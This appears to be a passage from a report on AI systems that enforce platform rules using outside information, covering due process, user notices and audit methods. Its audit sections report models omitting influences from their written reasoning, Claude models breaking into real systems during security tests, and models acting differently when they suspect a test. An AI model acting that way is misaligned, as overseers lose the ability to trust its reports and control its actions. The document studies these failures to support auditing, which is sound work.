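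Using another AI as the filter is less promising. *Capable but Careless* tested a model that removed private items from agents' messages before they were sent. Leaks fell from 38 to 10 percent, but the share of messages containing all the necessary information also fell, from 63 to 23 percent, because the filter lacked information about what each task required.

Fixed rules can also be too crude. The clinic's gate allows or refuses whole documents, so it can't release a diagnosis while withholding a billing code on the same page. In a forum, a permitted post may quote a forbidden one. When the rules block evidence that would have cleared someone, staff need a way to correct them.

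### Separating the investigator from the decider

Some companies need to search for outside information, for example to trace organised scams. They can let one system or team investigate and another decide. The investigator can search but cannot punish users. A person or a set of fixed rules then checks each item the investigator finds against the company's policy. The decider has no search tool and sees only the approved items.

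This arrangement keeps a shocking discovery from affecting the verdict just because the investigator came across it. It also gives the company an exact list of what the decider saw. But it takes longer, someone has to staff the approval step, and a decider who needs another fact has to request it in writing. Most reports of spam or insults don't need an investigator, so a company can reserve it for serious cases.

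The separation fails if the investigator and the decider can talk freely. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that systems of several AI agents create new ways for private information to spread. If an investigator answers a question with "I can't tell you what we found, but be careful with this one," the decider learns that the investigator found something concerning. An approver should therefore check any questions and answers. Summaries can also leak excluded information, so the file should contain the original posts wherever possible.

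If investigators refer only the members they have found something bad about, the decider may learn to treat the referral itself as evidence of guilt. The company can reduce this risk by also sending the decider ordinary cases in the same format, including some in which the investigator found nothing.

An AI may also fill gaps in an approved file with what it learned in training. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested AI judges on 300 claims paired with evidence from other claims. The judges should have left nearly all the claims undecided, but a small model decided 43 and a larger one decided 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, which suggests that the models relied partly on their training. Adding auditors that had to approve each finding made little difference when the auditors were as small as the judge, but larger auditors cut the number of claims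 the small judge decided from 43 to 25.

### Hiding the user's name

Knowledge from training is a particular problem when the user is well known, because some of the models that Wen and Li tested could identify people without searching the web. If a politician's real name appears above a borderline comment, the model may recall old scandals that no gate could have blocked. Replacing the name with "User A" makes this less likely and also removes a clue to the user's sex or ethnic background.

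The software has to replace the user's name everywhere, including in other members' replies. Even then, a model may recognise a famous person from their opinions or a description of their job. Removing those details could make the comment impossible to understand.

A moderator can't apply some rules without knowing the account's name. For example, they can't judge whether an account impersonates a celebrity if the name is hidden. The company can reveal the name for the impersonation question and keep it hidden for any others.

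### Clearing memory between cases

An AI that remembers earlier cases can use excluded information in later ones. Suppose it read the member's racist posts during an investigation that the company later closed. If someone reports the same member a month later, those posts may affect the new verdict even though they are not in the new file. Starting every case with an empty memory prevents this.

Keeping information from the AI also helps when a user appeals. In the classification test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of another system's errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3 percent when it could see the original wrong label. An AI that reconsiders a ban should therefore not see the first verdict until it has reached its own.

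A system without memory can't detect that a member has broken the same rule four times or has returned after a ban. The company can keep confirmed violations in an ordinary database and release them only when they are relevant, for example to set the penalty after the decider has found a new violation. It also has to check whether information from old cases remains elsewhere. AI agents can pass it on through shared notes, and a model trained on past decisions may repeat the biases in them even after the company clears its memory.

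### How a grave outside fact can enter the file

In the children's game case, an adult whose chats are harmless may be the person named in a court record of a grooming conviction. Suppose the game's published rules exclude people with such convictions, and the law allows the company to process the record. The company normally keeps outside information from its deciders, but it has written one exception in advance. They may see a conviction for a sexual offence against a child if the company has confirmed the player's identity.

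The investigator obtains the record from the court, not from a website that copied it, and checks that no later court has overturned the conviction. The investigator then compares the name and date of birth on the record with those from the player's identity check. A named member of the child safety team reviews this evidence, approves or refuses the exception and records the reason. The company can pause the player's private chats for a few days, because a child could be harmed while the team works.

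If the team member approves the exception, the file gets a short entry giving the type of offence, the date of the conviction and how the company confirmed the player's identity. The entry leaves out the court's description of the crime, newspaper reports and anything else the search turned up. The rule doesn't depend on those details, and they could prejudice whoever decides the case.

The company then decides two questions separately. One decider sees the chat log but not the conviction, checks whether the player broke a chat rule, and finds no violation. Another sees the conviction and the rule on convictions, but not the chat log, and decides whether the rule excludes the player. A single decider that saw both the chat log and the conviction might have mistaken an offer to help with a difficult level for grooming and recorded a false violation. Any ban would rest only on the conviction,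 and the company could tell the player so.

Without a published rule on convictions, the company could use the record only to monitor the player more closely. It could send more of the player's messages for review without telling the reviewer why. If the dates of birth don't match, the team member refuses the exception, the investigator deletes the record, and neither decider learns of the search.

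## Telling the user and hearing the reply

A forum member banned over a heated comment can reread the comment and argue about what it meant. If the ban also rests on an account that an AI found on another site, the member may not know that anyone searched for one. The member is the best person to say whether that account is theirs, but can't do so unless the forum mentions it.

Courts and public authorities have rules for telling people the case against them and hearing their reply, which lawyers call due process in the United States and natural justice in Britain. Evidence from outside a service makes each of these rules harder to follow.

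| Norm | What it requires | What can go wrong in the forum case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Telling the person which rule is at issue and what the evidence is | The member hears about the comment but not the other account |
| Chance to answer | Hearing the person before the decision, or soon after it in an emergency | The member explains the comment but can't deny owning the account |
| Neutral decider | A decider with no stake in the result and an open mind | The AI that went looking for evidence also judges it |
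| Reasons | An explanation of the decision | The explanation quotes only the comment, though the other posts changed how the AI read it |
| Appeal | Review by someone else | The reviewer relies on the same unconfirmed link |
| Decision on the record | Using only evidence that the person can see | The search results never enter the file |

The law sometimes lets the same body investigate a case and judge it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate a doctor and then decide his case. The law is much stricter about secret evidence. A company can meet that standard by keeping a decision record, which contains all the evidence behind a decision and can be shown to the user. If search results influence the AI but are left out of the record, the user can't respond to them and the appeal won't review them.

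### Judges who search the web

Judges can search the web as easily as an enforcement AI can, but American judicial ethics forbids most such searches. Rule 2.9(C) of the American Bar Association's model code bars judges from investigating the facts of a case themselves, and a comment extends this to electronic sources. In December 2017 the bar association applied the rule to the internet in Formal Opinion 478. According to the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018), one reason was that online information may be short-lived, biased or false.

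The parties must be able to challenge any information that is "of factual consequence in determining the case", a test quoted in McGuireWoods' *ABA-478*. Judges may not research parties or jurors online, or even read up on a general subject to settle a disputed fact. So a judge hearing the forum case couldn't search for the member's other accounts, or privately look up whether "weekend visitors" is a code name for immigrants.

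The ban on judges researching facts has an exception for facts that are generally known and beyond reasonable dispute. Many states also let judges consult court files. ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* explains that judges who do this online must check that the records concern the same person, leave sealed records alone and tell the parties. The children's game company should likewise tell the player that it has found a conviction. Judges may not get around the ban by asking a clerk to search. Similarly, a company doesn't solve the problem by having one AI search and brief another, unless the user can see the briefing.

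In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that a judge had imposed after reading a report with a confidential section the defence lawyers had not seen. The jury had recommended life imprisonment. Florida argued that people would speak less freely to investigators if defendants could read what they said. Justice John Paul Stevens replied, in an opinion for three justices, that a promise of secrecy may also encourage people to pass on rumours. Courts demand special care in death penalty cases, so *Gardner* doesn't settle what smaller cases require. But the point about rumours also applies to people who report a forum member knowing that the member will never see the accusation.

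A company can fairly object to a total ban on its AI searching for evidence. American courts rely on two opposing sides to find it, but a forum has no prosecutor, so somebody else has to look. That need doesn't justify keeping the evidence secret from the user. German administrative courts investigate the facts themselves, yet may base a judgment only on facts and evidence that the parties had a chance to comment on.

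### How much process an account ban deserves

A full hearing before every deleted comment would be absurd. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide how much process a case needs. A court weighs:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

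The case concerned George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government stopped without first holding a hearing. The agency had told him its provisional conclusion and let him reply in writing, and he could still have a full hearing afterwards. The Court held that this was enough, partly because such decisions depend mostly on medical reports and not on whether a witness seems truthful.

An account ban hurts some users far more than others. A forum account with three posts is easy to replace, while a streamer may lose most of their income. The risk of error is high when the evidence comes from account linking. In the earlier example where only 1 percent of members had an account on the other site, more than half of the system's links were wrong.

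Suppose a forum is about to ban 1,000 members because of linked accounts, and 80 percent of the links are correct. It writes to all of them first, and 400 reply. Staff spend 15 minutes on each reply and clear half of the 200 members whose links are wrong. This takes 100 hours and prevents 100 wrongful bans, or one hour for each. That hour is well spent if the ban would take away someone's income, but possibly not if nobody has used the account for years. Some of the 800 members whose links are correct will lie about owning the linked account, so the forum should look for the kind of confirmation described earlier before it believes a denial.

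The test also allows for emergencies. The children's game company could pause a player's private chats immediately and ask them about the conviction afterwards. If a spammer registers 10,000 accounts overnight, writing to each account before closing it would achieve nothing, and an appeal process is enough.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test treats a hearing only as a way to avoid mistakes. People also want a hearing because it is a sign of respect, and they may accept a bad result more readily if someone has listened. The research on blocked Wikipedia editors gives this some support, since their later behaviour was related to whether they thought the block was fair.

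### Why these duties bind governments but not platforms

The due process clauses of the US Constitution limit federal and state governments, not private companies. The Supreme Court held in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that a private organisation does not become part of the state just by hosting other people's speech. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to YouTube in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). Both cases concerned free speech, but the distinction between public and private also applies to due process.

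The best argument for extending these duties is that a large platform can harm people as much as some government agencies can. American law already recognises this in a few places. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance* (2000), California's highest court held that an insurer powerful enough to seriously damage a doctor's practice may have to follow a fair procedure before dropping the doctor from its list of preferred providers. A streamer could make a similar argument about Twitch, but would have to convince a court that Twitch has comparable power, and Section 230 might block the claim. The argument for these duties is stronger when a platform investigates what people do elsewhere, because it is then doing more than moderating its own service.

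The main arguments against telling users about the evidence and hearing their replies are the work involved and a host's freedom to choose whom to admit. A volunteer moderator can't hold hearings, and a persistent bully could use a formal procedure to wear volunteers down. These are good reasons to require less from small communities and for minor penalties, but weaker reasons to withhold the evidence, because software that has compiled a file about a user can usually send that user a copy.

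### Visa holders and their social media

Governments owe people notice even where they have wide discretion, as in immigration. Law360's *1st Circ. Backs Notice Requirement For 3rd-Country Removals* reports that a federal appeals court largely upheld limits on sending deportees to countries other than their own. The government must warn them first and give them a meaningful chance to object if they may face persecution or torture there.

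The government's review of foreign students' political speech had few such protections. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted findings about the review from an earlier Massachusetts trial. In March 2025, immigration officials assembled a team to review about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of Israel, Jews or the United States. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the names, and senior officials approved action against almost everyone whose name reached them. The Massachusetts judge called the process "essentially frictionless". The officials had no clear definition of antisemitism or support for terrorism, and their evidence included protests, newspaper opinion pieces and social media posts.

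These findings describe people working through lists, but three labour unions allege in a separate lawsuit that the government also uses AI to monitor what visa holders and other noncitizens write online. The unions trace this monitoring to a programme called "Catch and Revoke", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. Law360 reported that the government argued the unions had no standing to sue. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to continue, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which represents the unions. His decision doesn't prove the allegations, because judges generally assume that allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

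On 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise of the California court held that using the two provisions to deport people or revoke their visas for protected speech violates the First Amendment. She also found both provisions too vague under the Fifth Amendment. One lets the Secretary of State deport someone for lawful statements if he "personally determines" that their presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest, so noncitizens have to guess what he will object to. The government said it needed broad discretion. Wise accepted that it has considerable authority over immigration and foreign affairs, but not that this authority overrides the Constitution.

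She declared the law but did not issue an injunction. Only the Supreme Court may issue one against the deportation provision. In the Massachusetts case, the judge set the deportation policy aside on 22 January 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. He also ordered extra protection for members of the academic groups that had sued, but an appeals court put that protection on hold. The appeal is ongoing, and the government filed *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) on 29 October.

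The vagueness ruling concerns notice of the rule itself, which people need long before anyone accuses them. Platforms have a similar problem when they ban "harm" outside their service without defining it. The case also provides evidence that such reviews discourage lawful speech. Noncitizen students at *The Stanford Daily* quit, refused assignments and asked the newspaper to remove their old articles. One former student at another university deleted her social media account, although she knew of no government action against her.

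### What users can already demand

European users have the strongest rights. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires any service that hosts users' posts to explain why it removed a post or suspended an account. The explanation must include the facts the service relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. If the forum deleted the member's comment because of posts on another site, it would have to mention those posts.

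Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 then lets them go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body charges users little or nothing, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Businesses with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover are exempt from both articles, though not from Article 17.

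Article 17 may not cover bans based entirely on outside information. It applies to restrictions that a service imposes because of "information provided by the recipient", which normally means the user's posts. A company that bans a player only because of a conviction could argue that it owes no statement of reasons, since the player's posts had nothing to do with the ban. Article 20 has much the same limit.

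The GDPR partly fills this gap because it covers personal data from any source. Under Article 15, users can ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them and any available information on where it came from. Under Article 14, a company that gets data about someone from elsewhere must usually tell them within a month, even if they don't ask. A forum that searched for a member's other accounts may therefore have to disclose the search even if it took no action.

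Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Losing work is a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, though losing access to a hobby forum probably isn't. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied Article 22 to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff meaningfully reviewed the decisions.

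A company can't avoid Article 22 just by splitting the work. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a German credit agency was itself making automated decisions when it produced scores that lenders relied on heavily. If moderators approve nearly every ban that an AI recommends, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision.

In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. The forum member, for example, might learn that the comment would have stayed up if the AI hadn't found the other account. If a company claims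 that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the user may see.

Americans have similar rights only in certain areas. If a company refuses someone credit, insurance or a job because of a report covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it must send an adverse-action notice. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and explains the person's right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Employers must provide the report before they act, so an applicant can point out that a conviction in it belongs to someone with the same name, but no general federal law gives a banned forum member the same chance.

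The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, are a voluntary standard for platforms everywhere. Under the principles, companies should tell users which rule they broke and how the company detected the violation. Users should be able to add information when they appeal, and someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal. The principles deal mainly with posts on the platform, so a company can follow them closely without a policy on outside information.

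### Failed appeals at Meta and Discord

In March 2026 Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her case from The New York Times. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so the Digital Services Act should have given them the right to more than an automated appeal and the right to take the dispute to an independent body.

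Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta had said in March that people would stay involved in such appeals.

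Meta replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are poor evidence about the new systems' accuracy, but they still show that the appeals failed to correct the mistakes.

Discord's failure had a more ordinary cause, a bug. Its software compares images with known harmful material, and it mistook harmless pictures, including chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft, for matches. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the system should have paused uploads while a person checked the image, but the bug made it ban the account instead and then stopped it from lifting the ban. Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May 2026 onwards, plus 200 from the final weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*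 reports that Discord's technology chief put the total at about 8,200. Discord said it had restored every account, but a note that other users attached to its statement disputed this.

That is a tiny share of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but some of those affected may have waited weeks for a correction. Users helped expose the problem by comparing the pictures they had posted. People banned because of outside information would find this much harder. If an AI had confused them with a stranger, for example, they couldn't find the cause in their own posts.

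### Protecting complainants without keeping the evidence secret

Disclosure can put people in danger. A woman who reports that a streamer assaulted her may face retaliation if he learns that she complained, and removing her name won't help if only she could have described the event. The Digital Services Act lets platforms name the person who reported a post only where strictly necessary. The GDPR likewise limits access to data where that access would harm others.

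A company can often disclose the evidence without identifying the complainant. The racist posts in the forum case are public, so the forum can show them to the member without saying who reported the comment. When the facts would identify the complainant, the company should ask her permission before disclosing them. If she refuses, it can look for other evidence or take steps that don't accuse anyone, such as helping her block the streamer. It could also let an independent reviewer question her and give the streamer a summary.

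British courts faced a similar conflict over secret intelligence. In *Secretary of State v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which severely restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must know enough about the allegations to answer them, even if the sources stay secret. A platform that followed this rule would sometimes have to leave an account open even though staff believe the complainant. But a platform might reasonably give the user a less detailed summary when the alternative is leaving other users in danger. Twitch's policy is to notify people during an investigation only in some cases, which leaves room for such choices.

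The other worry is that if a company lists every clue it used to link two accounts, rule-breakers will learn how to hide the next one. But the user needs to know only which account the company has linked to them, not every technical signal behind the link. An independent reviewer can check the signals that the company withholds. The company can also delay the notice for a few days if a scammer might destroy evidence or move money, as long as it sends the notice before the decision becomes final.

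A notice can itself invade someone's privacy. If the AI links a teenager's forum account to another account where he discusses being gay, his parents might see an email about the other account. The forum should show the details only after the user logs in, and should never include a legal name that the user hasn't given it.

### A model notice for the forum case

Suppose the forum's published rules ban coded slurs and let moderators use outside posts only to work out what a phrase means. The forum could write to the member as follows.

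> A member reported your comment of 3 December in the immigration thread. We have not decided whether it breaks rule 4, which bans slurs, including coded ones. If it does, we will delete the comment and suspend your account for seven days. You can keep posting in the meantime. We are asking about the phrase "weekend visitors". An AI system searched the web and found a public account on another site whose author uses this phrase to mean immigrants. We have attached the account's name and the three relevant posts. The system thinks the account is probably yours because it has the same nickname and mentions the same town, but someone else could have copied those details. We will not use the posts against you unless we find better evidence that you wrote them. Please tell us by 17 December what you meant by the phrase, whether the account is yours, and anything else we should consider. You do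 not have to give your real name, and we will not treat silence as an admission. A moderator will decide using only your comment, the discussion around it, the attached posts and your reply. We will send you the reasons, and you can then appeal within six months to a moderator who has not worked on the case. You can ask us at any time for a copy of the information we hold about you.

The notice gives the member something specific to deny or explain. It names the possible penalty, so they can judge whether a reply is worth the effort. It also commits the forum to a fixed decision record. An audit would need to check whether the reasons the forum later sends are the real ones.

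If the member denies owning the account or doesn't reply, and the forum finds no better evidence, the moderator has to judge the comment by its words and the discussion around it. Neither breaks a rule, so the comment stays up. If the forum finds this unacceptable, it can rewrite rule 4 to ban the phrase itself, which would also tell all other members what not to write.

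## Auditing whether outside information influenced decisions

The forum promises in its notice that a moderator will decide using only the evidence listed there. It could break that promise unknowingly, because the moderator might rely on a case summary by an AI that had read other posts by the same author. To find out whether this happens, an auditor can change a case and see whether the decision changes, leave an invented detail for the AI to find, or check the records of what the AI looked up.

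### Why the AI's explanation is not proof

The easiest audit would be to read the reasons the AI gives for its decisions. Many models also work through the problem in a written chain of thought before answering, and an auditor could search it for mentions of the member's other accounts.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out information that influenced their answers. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent.

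The same thing happens in decisions that resemble enforcement. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about job applicants, loans and university places. One test added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications with identical finances. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications, it rejected the first, calling the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern, and approved the second, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. Someone who read just one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable. A forum AI that has seen a member's racist posts elsewhere could similarly remove a comment it would otherwise have left up and blame the comment's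 "hostile tone".

It is unclear how much more accurately newer models state their reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length generally give more accurate reasons than other models, but not entirely accurate ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, and another in which models' explanations appeared faithful but omitted key factors. But when Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a counterpart that lacked this training, both had the same number of undisclosed biases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening.

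A model may mention an influence when explaining its choices in one task but not in another. When Marioriyad and colleagues attached invented dates to texts, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46 percent of its explanations for factual answers, but never for creative writing. Yet the dates shifted its choices by similar amounts, 37 percentage points for factual answers and 31 for creative writing. So an enforcement AI that reports using outside information in spam cases may not report it when judging slurs.

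An AI mentioning a fact does not prove that the fact affected its decision, either. In the loan task, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' ethnic background but called it irrelevant. If an explanation mentions an outside account, the auditor knows that the information reached the AI, but still has to test whether it changed the decision.

### How to run a paired test

Suppose the forum wants to know whether racist posts from another site affect how its AI judges borderline comments. An auditor could take these steps:

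1. Collect 1,000 past cases, mostly borderline ones, because an outside fact is unlikely to change the decision on obvious spam.
2. Make two versions of each case, with the same comment, discussion and rules. Add racist posts from another site to one version and harmless posts of similar length to the other, since extra text can affect a decision whatever it says.
3. Submit each version as a separate case, in random order, with the AI's memory cleared and the settings it uses for live cases.
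4. Submit the harmless versions a second time, to see how often the AI changes its mind about identical cases.
5. Count how many decisions became harsher and how many became milder when the racist posts were present.

Suppose the AI removes 40 comments only when it sees the racist posts, and removes 12 others only when it sees the harmless ones. The other 948 decisions stay the same. If the racist posts made no difference, each of the 52 changes would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 26 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

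(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784 / 52 ≈ 15.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5 percent of tests, and 15.1 or more in about one test in 10,000. The auditor can therefore be confident that the racist posts made the AI harsher. The posts led to 28 extra removals per 1,000 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 42.

The repeat run in step 4 shows how much of the change in decisions is random. If 20 decisions change between two runs of identical cases, about half in each direction, then most of the 12 milder decisions are probably noise. The repeat run can also help reveal an effect that McNemar's test can't detect. Suppose the racist posts make 30 decisions harsher and 30 milder, because they expose some coded slurs but show that other remarks were jokes. The test statistic would be zero, but 60 changed decisions, compared with 20 in the repeat run, would show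 that the AI was using the posts.

Small audits miss modest effects. With 100 cases instead of 1,000, the same AI might make four decisions harsher and one milder, which gives a value of only 1.8. Testing many facts leads to false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant facts and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time should expect about one. A common remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.25 percent here. The result from the 1,000-case audit would still meet that threshold.

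The forum's rules let the AI use outside posts to work out what a phrase means. To separate this permitted influence from forbidden influence, the auditor can run the test with two kinds of racist outside posts. One kind uses "weekend visitors" to mean immigrants, and the other is just as abusive but never uses the phrase. If the second kind also leads to more removals, the AI is judging the member's character.

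*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audits a harder case, the reclaimed slur. Members of a group may use such a word among themselves without insult, so the speaker's membership in the group can properly change the decision. A paired test would show that membership affected the decision, but people would still have to judge whether it should have.

What the audit tests also depends on where the auditor adds the outside fact. Adding it directly to the AI's instructions shows what would happen if the company's safeguards failed. Adding it where the live system would normally look for evidence tests the safeguards as well. In the children's game, the auditor could add the player's conviction to the evidence available to the whole system and check whether the decider that judges chats finds more violations. The number of violations should not rise, because that decider should never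 see the conviction.

### What paired tests have found

Economists have long run paired tests, sending employers identical résumés under different names to see which applicants get called back. Researchers now do the same with AI systems. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White.

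Such tests often give conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one in which models gave worse advice to people whose names suggested they were women or from racial minorities. In another, which used more than 750,000 prompts, models favoured White female-sounding names.

Arcuschin and colleagues found biases in favour of women and minority applicants, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. A language model read 30 sample cases and proposed factors to test, and the researchers then tested these on 766 to 2,500 cases each. Two models favoured loan applications in formal language, and one favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. This approach would suit outside information, because nobody can list in advance everything a search might find about a user. But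 it can't detect the influence of a fact that the language model never proposes, and the two versions of a case being compared may differ in more than the intended fact. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found much less bias in five newer models. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, changing only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after the correction. The newer models may really be less biased, but names are a weak signal of race and gender, and the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

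The test's setup mattered at least as much as the names. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, roughly as much as any demographic effect in the study. When the researchers compared the same applications, rewording the instructions made a difference of only 0.01 points to Black candidates' scores. The apparent drop was 0.32 points in a check where the Black and White names came with different applications. An auditor should therefore keep the outside fact in the same place in every file and compare only versions of the same case.

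Someone else's verdict on a user may influence an AI much more than a name does. In the content-classification experiment described earlier, which was also a paired test, a wrong earlier label turned about one in ten correct judgements into errors. An audit of only 100 cases would probably detect an effect of that size.

### How to plant a fact

An auditor can plant false information outside the service to find out whether an enforcement AI looks there. Mapmakers have sometimes done something similar, drawing streets that don't exist so that they can recognise copies of their maps.

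The auditor opens a test account on the forum under an unusual nickname and posts there for a few weeks. The auditor also opens an account with the same nickname on another site and mentions an invented detail there that appears nowhere on the forum, such as membership of a gardening club that doesn't exist. Once search engines can find the page, a colleague reports one of the test account's forum comments. The auditor then looks for the club's name in the case file and in the AI's searches, reasoning and notice to the user. If the name appears in any of these, the AI, or someone supplying it with information, has looked outside the forum. If the auditor uses several outside sites, naming a different club on each shows which site the information came from.

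Planting a harmless detail can show that the AI searched for outside information, but not whether the search affected its decision. To measure the effect, the auditor needs pairs of similar test accounts, with a damaging detail planted for one account in each pair. The detail could be a post in which the user admits that another forum banned them for harassment. These accounts take time to build, so audits usually have few pairs. If the two accounts get different decisions in only six pairs, all six differences must go in the same direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Chance alone would produce that result about 3 percent of the time.

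The damaging detail must not harm anyone, so the auditor should choose a name that no real person has and delete the invented posts afterwards. The moderators who handle the case shouldn't know about the test, but a senior employee should, so that the company doesn't pass the fictitious offender's details to other companies.

If the planted detail doesn't turn up, the forum's AI may still be using outside information. It may not have connected the two accounts, or may have searched only for certain kinds of user. It may also have read the page without mentioning the club, so the auditor should check what the AI retrieved as well as what it wrote.

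Nobody seems to have published a planted-fact test of an enforcement AI. Researchers have instead planted known biases to check their own audits. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants without revealing it, and their method detected 34 of the 40 biases. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their patient rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero. A forum's auditor could secretly instruct a copy of the AI to be harsher on members with racist accounts elsewhere, then run the paired test on it. If the test misses the planted bias, a clean result on the live system is only weak evidence that the AI ignores those accounts.

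### How to review the logs

A log review checks what the AI did in live cases. It is possible only if the company records every search, every file the AI opened and the source of every piece of evidence. Software can first check all the logs for forbidden actions, such as a web search during a spam case. People then read a random sample of cases in full and trace each piece of evidence to its source. They also compare the logs with the decision record to see whether the AI read anything that the user can't see.

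If reviewers read 300 random cases and find no breach, they can rule out a breach rate above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. If 1 percent of all decisions involved a breach, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. On a platform that makes a million decisions a year, up to about 10,000 could still involve a breach. The highest rate that reviewers can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean cases.

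This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every breach they see. If they notice only 80 percent, 300 clean cases rule out only rates above about 1.2 percent. It also assumes that the sample is random. A review of appealed cases may find more breaches and help the company fix them, but it can't show how common breaches are overall.

An AI can read far more logs than people can, but it makes mistakes. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models during its tests. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI checked it against examples people had found by hand. AISI also treated the monitor's counts as minimums. A company could do the same with known breaches of its policy on outside information.

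Even a good reviewer will miss a breach if the relevant logs are left out of the audit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had left out, where Claude also turned out to have internet access. It then checked about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found no further incidents as serious as the first four. An auditor of an enforcement AI should likewise confirm that the logs cover every tool, helper AI and outside contractor.

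Logs show what information reached the AI, but not whether it affected the decision. They also omit what the AI already knew about a user from training. An auditor can detect the influence of such knowledge by comparing decisions on the same content with the user's name shown and hidden.

### When the AI suspects a test

A paired test is misleading if the AI behaves better during audits than in live cases. Suspecting a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour.

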